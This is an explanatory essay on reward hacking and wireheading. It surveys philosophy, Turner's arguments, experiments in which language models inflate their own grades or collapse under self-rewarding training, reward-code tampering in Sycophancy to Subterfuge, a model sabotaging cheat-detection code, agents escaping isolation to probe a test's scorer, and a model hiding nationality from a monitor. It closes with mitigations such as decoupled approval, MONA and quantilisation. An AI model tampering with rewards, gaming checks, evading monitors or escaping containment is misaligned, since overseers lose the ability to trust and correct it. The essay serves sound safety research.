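Hedonists would still reject most of Bostrom's examples. Smiles on paralysed faces and molecular smiles involve no pleasure. The vats of dopamine circuits might not either, if dopamine produces wanting without liking, as Berridge argues. A hedonist who wanted to build a machine that maximises pleasure would find pleasure as hard to specify as anyone else finds happiness.

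The standard objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagines a machine that can give you any experiences you like. While floating in a tank, you would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thinks most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and be certain kinds of people, not just have the experience of it. If so, we value something besides how our lives feel from the inside.

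Hedonists reply that people may refuse to enter the experience machine because they fear it will break down, or because they are attached to the life they already have. Someone who learned that she had been in the machine since birth might well choose to stay. And even if people want things other than pleasure, it doesn't follow that getting those other things makes their lives better.

Nozick's thought experiment can't settle what is good, but it is good evidence of what many people want now. Nozick also lets his reader choose whether to plug in, while Bostrom's machine would give people no choice. A hedonist who would plug in could still object to an agent that plugged in everyone else, if only because the agent might be wrong about what they were feeling.

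## What systems trained by reward have done

Most of the agents described so far exist only as formulas. Each one predicts how much reward or utility its options would bring and picks the option with the most. Developers train language models, by contrast, by running the model, scoring what it does, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A system trained this way may never compare its options by the reward they would bring, so a theory about reward-maximising planners may not apply to it.

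### Reinforcing what has already happened

Many training programs use policy-gradient methods, which work roughly like this. The model produces several answers to the same question, and the program gives each answer y a reward r(y). It then calculates the answer's advantage:

A(y) = r(y) − the average reward for that question

The training program makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in five, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The average reward is 0.2, so a right answer has an advantage of 0.8 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.2. This process can improve the model's answers even if the model has no internal representation of reward.

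Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward changes how a system thinks but doesn't automatically become what the system wants. He therefore did not expect training to produce reward optimizers, systems that would rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without reward.

His objection is strongest for actions that the system has never tried. Suppose the chess program, which wins half its games, forges its reward in a fraction p of them. Its average reward is then 0.5 + 0.5p. In the standard way of representing such a choice, each round of training pushes the program towards forgery with a strength proportional to

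0.5 × p(1 − p).

When the program's chance p of forging in a game is one half, the push toward forging is 0.125. When p is 0, there is no push. When p is one in a million, the push is about 250,000 times smaller than at one half, and the program has only about a 1 per cent chance of forging at least once in 10,000 games. An agent that plans can use a delusion box because it believes the box will work, but a program that learns only by reinforcement must first forge by chance.

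### Learners that look ahead

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the learner doesn't use a separate model of the world to predict where its actions will lead. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, contrasts his claim with the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Critics of the essay often mention AlphaZero, which plays board games by searching through possible moves and learns from the results. They consider the methods Turner discussed a narrow and largely obsolete class.

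Some of this disagreement is about words, since a training algorithm can optimize for reward while the system it produces pursues something else. For example, a breeder may use a stopwatch to select greyhounds for speed, but the dogs run because they are chasing the hare. The substantive disagreement is over what a trained system would do if it could tell that getting the reward and doing the task required different actions.

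Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects this to matter more for future systems. His *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) replies to researchers who think powerful AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents. Byrnes agrees, and expects such agents to have more in common with MuZero, a 2019 program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan, than with language models. But he strongly disagrees with their claim that they already know, at least in outline, how to make such agents follow instructions or care about people.

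People plan and learn from reward, yet they sometimes refuse to wirehead. A mathematician would probably turn down a drug that produced the feeling of having proved a famous conjecture. A commenter on Byrnes's post adds the case of a captured revolutionary who lets himself be tortured to death rather than give up a secret. The commenter suggests that evolution made part of human motivation work like a utility function over states of the world or histories, and that people partly learn this function through social rewards. Another reply was that people have innate drives such as curiosity and the wish to be admired, rather than an innate reward for proofs, and that a mathematician may come to value proofs because working on them has satisfied those drives.

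Whether a planning machine would refuse in the same way depends on how it scores the futures it predicts. Suppose a cleaning robot can tidy a room for a reward of 0.8 or overwrite its reward with a 1. If it scores each plan by the reward it predicts, it will overwrite. But many learners score plans with values learned from past experience. A robot that has only ever received reward for tidying might value tidying at 0.8 and overwriting, which resembles nothing it has been rewarded for, at 0.1. It would then tidy the room even if it correctly predicted that overwriting would give it a higher reward.

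The robot may lose this protection as it learns. If it overwrites its reward by accident and moves its estimate halfway towards the result each time, its estimated value of overwriting rises from 0.1 to 0.55, then 0.775, then 0.89. After three accidents it prefers overwriting to tidying. A robot that foresaw this change and judged it by its present values, as a realistic agent does, would avoid the accidents.

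Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it. If a model already has a concept of reward, training can strengthen its habit of thinking about reward. The model may also have absorbed the idea that clever AI systems seek reward, and behave that way itself. Turner still predicts that ordinary training alone will not turn a model into a reward optimizer.

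He has also said that he would be proved wrong by a system that, in varied situations, chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time, and that also tried to influence the reward signal. The system would have to acquire this tendency from standard training, not from instructions or examples of reward-seeking.

### Models that grade themselves

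In the most direct experiment on wireheading in language models, Africa and Ting gave the models control of their own grades. They first proved a lemma about when manipulating a reward beats working for it. They assumed that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that some manipulating action has an expected reward of 1 in every state, and that honest actions earn at most r, which is less than 1.

An agent that manipulates at every step gets 1/(1 − γ), the highest value possible. If it works honestly for one step and behaves optimally afterwards, it gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

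1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r.

If the best reward for honest work is 0.2 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, manipulating the reward is worth 10, and working for one step first is worth at most 9.2. The gap of 0.8 is the same for every discount factor because the agent can go back to manipulating at the next step, so it loses reward only once.

The lemma therefore depends on manipulation always being available. If the designers would shut the agent down for good after its first manipulation, cheating would be worth 1 in total, while honest work would be worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the agent would do better to stay honest. The lemma also leaves out the uncertainty in Ring and Orseau's model, where the agent had to be fairly sure that the delusion box existed before using it.

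A lemma about optimal behaviour can't show what training will produce, so Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. They used REINFORCE, one of the model-free methods that Turner's essay covers.

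The runs differed in who graded the answers and whether the grade counted:

| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward? | Grade inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score | Not applicable |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

Grade inflation is the average grade a model gives itself minus its average accuracy. The Honest and Selfgrade models answered the same prompts, so comparing them separates the effect of controlling the reward from the effect of being asked for a grade.

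When Llama graded its own summaries and those grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when the grades came from outside the model. In their summary of the work, Africa and Ting describe models giving themselves perfect 10s while ignoring the task.

This happened quickly because cheating was easy to find. A chess program may forge a reward only by a one-in-a-million accident, but a model asked to grade its own work can give itself a high grade on the first attempt, so training has plenty of high grades to reinforce.

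The models were also overconfident when their grades had no effect on reward. Inflation on summaries was still about 0.55, so control of the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92. Some of the remaining 0.55 may not be overconfidence, because Africa and Ting measured accuracy on summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference version. A good summary that uses different words can score badly, so a model that rated it highly might be more accurate than ROUGE.

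Inflation was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that a sure reward is more attractive when the task is ambiguous and honest success less certain. A simpler possibility is that film reviews left less room for inflation, even if the models' tendency to inflate was the same on both tasks. A model's grade can't exceed 1, so a model that classifies 80 per cent of reviews correctly can't inflate its grade by more than 0.20.

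Models that wireheaded did not always fail at the task. Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its own grades. Africa and Ting think a capable enough model might treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add up. But in this experiment, only the grade earned reward. Mistral may have kept its arithmetic skill because nothing in training selected against it, or it may have given itself higher grades when its answers were right.

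These results fit Turner's account, which predicts that models rewarded for writing high grades will learn to write high grades. To test whether the models had come to want reward, researchers could offer a trained model a different way of getting it, or a high grade that no longer earned reward. Africa and Ting did not try this. They warn that models with a better understanding of their situation might inflate their grades even when the grades have no effect on reward, because a good grade could influence whether people trust or deploy them.

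### Models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Researchers may let models score themselves because checking answers is expensive and people may not know the answers to the hardest questions. One widely used method is a majority vote among the model's own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and gave a reward of 1 to every attempt that matched it.

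This can improve a model without any outside information. Suppose that on each of 100 problems, the model gives its most common answer in 40 per cent of attempts and its second most common in 35 per cent. The most common answer is right on 60 problems and the second most common on the other 40, so attempts are right 38 per cent of the time on average. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 60 per cent. The model improves without learning any new mathematics, because it stops giving its less common answers.

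He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how fast this happens. If the majority answer has probability p, the ideal result of one update is a new probability of

p × e^(1/β) / [p × e^(1/β) + (1 − p)],

where β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the model's previous behaviour. With β = 1, a probability of 0.40 becomes 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Real updates go only part of the way, but the probability still approaches 1 if each update raises it and the majority answer stays the same. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for the model's most likely answer. Neither proof requires the answer to be right. On the 40 problems where the favourite is wrong, the same process takes the right answer from 35 per cent to 0.

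Training on single problems had much the same result. He and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for being certain. In 22 cases it became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

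In the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, the self-trained model was, at its best, about twice as accurate on new tests as the original. On two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained with the correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75 per cent of that model's final performance. But its accuracy on DAPO peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while its reward for giving consistent answers suddenly rose.

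By step 1,200 the model was answering 1 to every problem, whether it was about perfect squares or number bases, and surrounding the answer with meaningless text. All its attempts agreed, so it received the maximum reward.

### Why one answer for everything

The two proofs explain why a model would settle on one answer to each problem, but not why it would give the same answer to all of them. He and colleagues assume that the majority answer to each problem never changes. That assumption must fail in a run that ends with the model answering 1 to every problem, because its majority answers initially differed between problems.

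Shafayat and colleagues' explanation is that a large training set keeps supplying new problems, and a model that has settled its answers to old problems may still disagree with itself about new ones. If only 40 per cent of its attempts at a problem agree, its average reward is 0.4. A model that gives the answer 1 to every problem gets the full reward of 1, even on problems it has never seen. Doing this on easy problems, where 90 per cent of attempts already agree, would raise the reward by only 0.1.

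The results fit this explanation fairly well. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on only the easiest third of DAPO, the reward quickly settled at around 0.9 and the model did not collapse in three passes through the data. It also did not collapse when they trained it on a competition with 30 problems. It settled on its answers, and its accuracy stayed high.

He and colleagues tested the effect of training-set size by training a model for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 problems. The model remained stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. In three repetitions, it never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512. The small sets also changed its general behaviour less. It improved somewhat on other tests even when trained on 32 problems for which its majority answers were almost all wrong, so training at that scale can sharpen a model's answers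 elsewhere without spreading those mistakes.

A model can collapse while still being able to do the task. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that was trained with majority-vote rewards on science questions. At step 846, it answered 0 to every question. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model had learned to give an answer that did not follow from its reasoning.

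This is about as close as trained systems have come to the chess program with "return 1". The model scores 1 on every question, and its answers are useless. The votes used to score the model come from its own answers, so when it changes all of them together, it also changes the standard. When Shafayat and colleagues took the votes from the original, unchanging model instead, training stayed stable and the results were about as good as before.

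But nothing suggests that the model planned this. One attempt out of 32 can hardly change the vote, and no attempt needs to aim at changing it, because each round of training only has to favour whatever agreed slightly more often. The collapsed models also stayed active. They still produced text when given a question, and the one with the sugar problem did the calculation before discarding it. The experiments gave the models no way to protect their reward, so the results can't show whether a model in this state would try.

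Other measures of confidence fail in different ways. He and colleagues tried five kinds of self-generated reward, tuning the training settings for each. Nearly every version eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings led to collapse at around 1,000 steps. Models rewarded for the probability of their own answers tended to write very short ones, because a short answer has fewer words to be uncertain about. Models rewarded for low uncertainty often padded their answers with repeated words, which are easy to predict.

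Models varied greatly in how long they lasted. He and colleagues compared seven, counting the steps until fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards were accurate. The weakest model lasted 34 steps and the strongest 383. Models that lasted longer also tended to improve more when researchers trained them with correct answers. A better starting model produces more right answers for the process to reinforce, which delays the collapse but doesn't remove the incentive behind it.

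Self-judgement did better when checking an answer was much easier than finding it. In one task, a model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and then judge whether it had succeeded. Around training step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model kept getting better at the task. But arithmetic is unusually easy to check, and *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) finds that training a model against its own verdicts fails structurally when the judge has no reference answer to compare with.

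Later methods try to stop a wrong majority from taking over, for example by detecting when right answers are disappearing from the vote. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), these safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Researchers still disagree about when this kind of training works, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that some reported gains may have come from spurious rewards or from test questions that were already in the training data.

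### The "spiritual bliss attractor"

A better-known pattern in language models sounds like wireheading but is less closely related to it. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the company's pre-release tests, reported on conversations between two copies of the model. When they had no particular task, the copies often moved from philosophy to gratitude and then to spiritual language. Some conversations ended in strings of emoji or near silence. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss attractor".

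The "bliss" state is an attractor in the loose sense that many conversations ended in it. But nobody had changed either copy's utility function, and the system card did not show that the copies were raising or protecting a reward. A simpler explanation is that each copy responded warmly to the other's last message, so a slight tendency towards warmth grew with every exchange. The word "bliss" describes what the models wrote, and it is not known whether they felt it.

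### Reward tampering in larger models

Experiments with more capable models have looked for behaviour closer to deliberate interference. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that allowed cheating, starting with flattery and progressing to altering a checklist. They then gave the models access to the code that calculated their reward. Some models rewrote the code without having been trained to do so, but in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials.

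Turner takes the low figure as support for his view, since the models had an obvious chance to raise their reward and very rarely took it. The experiment shows that a habit of cheating can occasionally extend to tampering with the reward itself, but not how often this would happen if training then rewarded the tampering. The self-grading experiments suggest that the habit could then spread quickly.

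In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing the tasks. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

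The model kept behaving badly in other ways after it could score well by cheating, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system with an easy way to cheat will just use it and do nothing else. The theory that an agent will defend its reward doesn't fit either, because some of the bad behaviour earned no reward. The effect of the instruction suggests that the model had learned something about what kind of system it was, and that cheating it believed to be forbidden had made it more likely to do other forbidden things.

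### Agents that investigated the scorer

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in tests of how long a task it could complete. METR did not consider the resulting figures robust. In a much larger incident in July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

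METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed mainly interested in understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not in stealing the answers.

These agents were very active, but they had not secured a maximum score. Their behaviour therefore shows how hard agents may work to learn about a score, not what they would do once they controlled it. Their reason for studying the scorer is also unclear. They might value the score itself, or they might want to finish the task and use the scorer as the best available guide to what counts as finished. Even an agent that writes about getting a higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

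The incident is relevant to the argument by Cohen and colleagues that an advanced agent would take control of its reward. One objection to that argument was that a trained agent might never investigate where its reward comes from. The agents in July investigated a very similar question, and hundreds of them went outside the test to look for the answer.

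## Keeping the score out of the agent's reach

Designers who don't know a system's goals can still limit its influence on its score. Lenat did this with Eurisko after the heuristic H59 began assigning itself credit for other heuristics' discoveries. The heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any ordinary safeguard he might add, so he moved a small part of the code out of their reach.

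This left almost all of Eurisko free to change, which was the point of the program. But protecting code only stops heuristics from rewriting it. They can still exploit a mistake in it. If Lenat had written a rule that gave error-free work too much credit, protecting that rule would have prevented Eurisko from correcting it, and the program would have kept sitting idle at night.

### Hidden and temporary reward functions

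Yampolskiy groups Lenat's repair with other ways of making a reward function inaccessible, such as encrypting it or building it into hardware. He expects these to work on early systems and on any less capable than people. People and animals have a similar barrier, since they can't normally edit the genes and nerve cells behind their motives. People still adopt new goals at the level of ideas, so a fixed reward function doesn't have to make an agent inflexible. However, Yampolskiy expects science to give people more control over their own biology before long, so our reward functions may have been safe only because we didn't know how to change them.

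He expects this protection to backfire with a superintelligent system. A system without access to its own reward function may be less capable than an unrestricted one, which would give developers a reason to remove the restriction. The system could also break the security or get someone else to do it. If it realised that its designers had restricted it on purpose, it might try to influence them by any means available.

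Broken security and manipulated designers are concerns only if the system wants access to its score. A realistic agent, which judges changes by its present utility function, would not want to replace that function with one that is easier to satisfy. A system that values its reward signal might, but even if its reward function were perfectly protected, it could still feed that function false observations.

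The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports Yampolskiy's doubts about security. OpenAI's agents got around their isolation, although they were much less capable than the systems he had in mind. But they seem mainly to have been studying the test's scorer, which does not go as far as altering it.

A more lenient method lets the agent edit its reward function but restores the original after a fixed number of steps. Yampolskiy objects that the agent could make one temporary edit after another. If an edit takes one step to make and lasts for 100, the agent can keep its score at the maximum about 99 per cent of the time.

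### When any reward may be false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines how well an agent can do if it knows its rewards may be wrong. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

In their model, every state of the world has a true reward, and a corruption function C determines what the agent observes there:

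observed reward in s = C(s, true reward in s)

C turns any true reward into an observed reward of 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged where the sensor works. The same formula covers a software bug, a deceived supervisor and a signal that the agent has hijacked, because the model represents only the gap between true and observed reward.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.3 when it bakes cakes. If any kind of corruption is possible, both of these worlds fit what it has seen:

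| Activity | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baking cakes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the robot stands in the shower, it loses nothing in world A, but in world B it gets 0.7 less per step than it could have. If it bakes, it loses nothing in world B and 0.7 in world A. If it divides its time equally, it loses 0.35 per step in either world, and it can't do better than that in both.

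Everitt and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For every possible world there is a mirror image in which each true reward x becomes 1 − x and the corruption changes to compensate, so the agent observes the same things in both. It therefore behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step. This means no agent's worst-case loss can be less than half that of the worst possible agent. Intelligence and exploration don't help, because the agent can't observe any difference between the two worlds.

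An agent needs some limit on the corruption to do better, but a limit alone may not be enough. Suppose there are 100 states, at most two have false rewards, and the agent can visit them all and stay in any of them. It wants true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence. After visiting every state, it will usually settle on the one that seems best. But its observations may also fit a world in which that state is one of two false ones and is truly worth only 0.01, while the other false state is truly worth 1. In that world the agent loses 0.99 at every step, as much as an agent that maximised observed reward.

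This is a worst case, and it would be rare if faults occurred at random. Often they don't, because an agent that searches for high scores will tend to find the errors that inflate them. The racing program, for example, went round in circles because circling earned it a misleadingly high score.

### Asking from somewhere else

The robot can learn the shower's reward only by standing in it, where its sensor fails. If it could ask a person in the kitchen about the shower, the water couldn't affect the answer. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled reinforcement learning, because the agent can learn the reward of one state while it is in another.

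A robot visits two rooms, each truly worth 0 or 1, and knows that its sensor fails in at most one of them. It observes 0 in the first room and 1 in the second. If each observation concerns only the room the robot is in, the true values could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the robot can instead observe the values of both rooms from either one, and gets 0 and 1 each time, it can be certain that those are the true values, because any other pair would require the sensor to fail in both rooms.

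More generally, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from at least one place it knows to be safe. If the sensor fails in at most q places, the agent can also take a majority vote over observations from more than 2q places. With three faulty places, for example, observations from seven places must include at least four correct ones.

Everitt and colleagues think two existing methods could realistically meet these conditions. In one, the agent learns values from stories, which can describe almost any situation and reach the agent almost anywhere. In the other, a person occasionally carefully evaluates a situation, perhaps while the agent is back in the laboratory.

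Learning by watching people is less reliable, because their actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. The paper describes an agent that can be in one of two states. In one of them, it always misperceives a person as choosing the action that favours that state. Nothing it can observe from the other state contradicts this, so it stays in the first state forever.

This protection works against a fault tied to a particular place, but a robot that damaged its own receiver would carry the fault into every room, so q would soon include all of them. Similarly, a person who was wrong about showers would give the same wrong answer in the kitchen and the laboratory, and a majority vote would confirm it. Designers therefore have to know roughly how much of its evidence the agent could corrupt, which may be all of it if the agent can reprogram its own inputs.

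### Judging an action the agent did not take

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues apply a similar separation to training in *Avoiding tampering incentives in deep RL via decoupled approval* (2020). An overseer rates how good an action is, and training makes highly rated actions more likely. In ordinary training, the overseer rates the action that the agent has just taken, which may have interfered with the rating. Decoupled approval works differently:

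1. The agent draws an action at random from its current policy and carries it out.
2. It draws another action from the same policy, independently, and does not carry it out.
3. The overseer rates the second action, and training adjusts the probability of that action only.

Suppose an agent works half the time and tampers half the time. The overseer would honestly rate working at 0.8 and tampering at 0.1, but whenever the agent tampers, the rating comes out as 1 whatever action it concerns. The average ratings are then:

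| Action rated | Ordinary approval | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Tampering | 1 | 0.55 |

Training favours tampering under ordinary approval, but decoupled approval gives the false ratings of 1 to both actions equally often. Only the honest ratings then differ between the actions, so training favours working.

The benefit depends on how often the agent tampers. If it tampers with probability p, the average advantage of working is 0.7(1 − p). When p is close to 1, nearly every rating is false and the agent can learn little from training. The same happens if a single act of tampering permanently breaks the rating system. The agent gains nothing from this, but the overseer can no longer teach it anything.

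The method can work even if the agent knows how to tamper, but only if the tampering is crude. Suppose the agent could rig the system to give tampering a 1 and working a 0. If it tampered half the time, working would average 0.4 and tampering 0.55, so training would favour tampering again. An agent that tampered rarely would still learn to work, because the rigged ratings outweigh the honest ones only when the agent tampers more than about 41% of the time. But if the rigged system stayed in place after one accident, every later rating would push the agent towards tampering.

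### Approval one step at a time

Some tampering takes several steps, none of which achieves anything alone. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a small grid world in which an agent is supposed to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the task when it detects a block going in. The agent earns 1 for each block that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step.

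An agent that pushes in one block in 10 steps gets 0.9. It could instead push a block into the camera's line of sight and then put both blocks in the hole unobserved. Even if this took 30 steps, it would get 2 − 0.3 = 1.7.

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an action on everything that follows it, so the reward for the second block also reinforces the earlier push that blocked the camera. MONA trains each action only on

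immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

where the approval is an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. If the overseer sees no point in pushing a block in front of the camera, that move loses 0.01 and gains nothing. The overseer doesn't have to recognise it as the start of a trick.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives now, for instance by making a bad action look promising.

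In the camera world, the agent trained with MONA pushed in one block and stopped. Agents that optimised over enough future steps blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed to look further ahead to do the task. Even with a lot of noise, a range of horizons was still long enough for the task but too short for the cheat.

The other experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on tasks with two steps. In one, the model wrote up to ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It got a reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. Its programs passed these but did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the model got less reward in training, but its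 programs did better on the separate tests.

In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Another model checked the rewritten text for any mention of nationality.

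Ordinary training produced better decisions than anyone could make without knowing the applicant's nationality, and the monitor gave almost no penalties. The model had learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances as sound and an otherwise identical English teacher's as worrying. The MONA-trained model did about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not change its decisions.

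The monitor may have contributed little to this concealment. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid it. They suggest the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that ordinary training can produce a hidden code than that a monitor causes one.

### What MONA gives up

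The overseer's approval limits what the agent can learn. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would not have approved it. The final score in Go is perfectly reliable, so training on approval would sacrifice good moves to prevent a kind of cheating that can't happen.

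The trade is better when the final score is unreliable, as it was in the programming task. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought monitoring could still catch most cheating before it did serious harm. But they warned against training a system on a weak monitor's verdicts, which they compared to using a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives may be the kind the monitor can't detect.

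Designers might try to recover some of the lost performance by basing approval on results. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by giving each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and using the outcome as the approval. The model being trained could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to influence the fixed copy through its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. In the extreme case, an overseer who waited for the final result and calculated the usual sum of rewards would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

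An expert forecast could have the same effect. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a rewritten application would do, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the cheat without knowing about it. To avoid this, the overseer has to base approval on whether the plan makes sense to them rather than on its predicted score.

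MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises the tests and returns the stored answers. A model that grades its own work, as in Africa and Ting's experiment, can also inflate its reward in one step. Designers therefore have to divide tasks into steps small enough for an overseer to judge, and with a very capable system even one step might be too hard to judge. MONA removes the reward for long schemes whether or not the agent can think of them, but it can't prevent a system from pursuing such schemes for reasons it acquired elsewhere in training.

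### Choosing at random among the best

Quantilisation, an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, limits how hard the agent optimises. The agent chooses at random among all the options that score above some threshold, rather than always taking the one with the highest score.

Suppose 10 states falsely score 1 and are truly worth 0, while 200 states score 0.9 and are worth 0.9. An agent that maximises its score picks one of the 10 false states and gets 0. An agent that chooses at random among all 210 gets, on average,

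(200 × 0.9 + 10 × 0)/210 ≈ 0.86.

It does this without knowing which states are false, and needs only for the good states to outnumber the false ones. If n states score at least δ and at most q of them are false, the agent can expect a true reward of at least δ(1 − q/n).

With a threshold of 0.95, only the false states qualify and the agent gets 0. If there were another 790 states accurately scored at 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 would admit all 1,000 states and reduce the average to about 0.58. A designer has to set the threshold low enough to include plenty of accurately scored states, but no lower than necessary.

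Everitt and colleagues work out a suitable threshold for worlds where high rewards are common. If at most 0.1 per cent of states give false rewards, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with one that knows the true rewards. Under the same assumptions, the other agents had nearly the greatest possible loss.

Adding randomness to an ordinary learner gives less protection than using a quantiliser. Suppose one action leads to an honest state and 99 lead to the same false one. An agent that often picks actions at random will nearly always end up in the false state. A quantiliser picks at random between the two states, so it has an even chance of reaching the honest one.

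The conference version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* tests this in the software that Aslanides built for his mazes. The grid had several goal squares worth 0.9 and one square that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0. Each agent ran 100 times, for a million steps each time:

| Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard learner | 0.92 | 0.009 |
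| Softmax, which favours higher-valued actions but chooses randomly | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Quantilisers with three different thresholds | 0.92–0.93 | 0.67–0.77 |

The standard learner and the quantilisers were indistinguishable by their observed rewards alone. The quantilisers' true rewards varied widely between runs, about as much as one would expect if they settled on the false square roughly one time in five.

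That may be acceptable when a false state merely wastes the agent's time. In the model, true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can always leave a state. In the example with 210 states, the agent has nearly a 5 per cent chance of picking a false one. If a false state were worth −1,000, perhaps because the agent would take over the power supply to protect its score, the average true reward would be about −47. An agent that made a fresh choice every day would have less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding the false states for 100 days.

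The method is also hard to extend to tasks in which the agent has to keep moving. Many high-scoring policies may be different routes to the same false reward, so choosing among them at random isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues therefore have the agent choose among policies that get their reward from separate sets of states. The agent must then estimate the value of every fixed policy it could follow, and Everitt and colleagues describe the design as purely theoretical.

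Quantilisation relies on false states being rare among those the agent can reach, and a more capable agent may be able to reach more of them. If it found 200 ways to fake a score of 1 alongside the 200 honest states, a random choice among them all would be worth 0.45 on average, falling to about 0.08 if it found 2,000.
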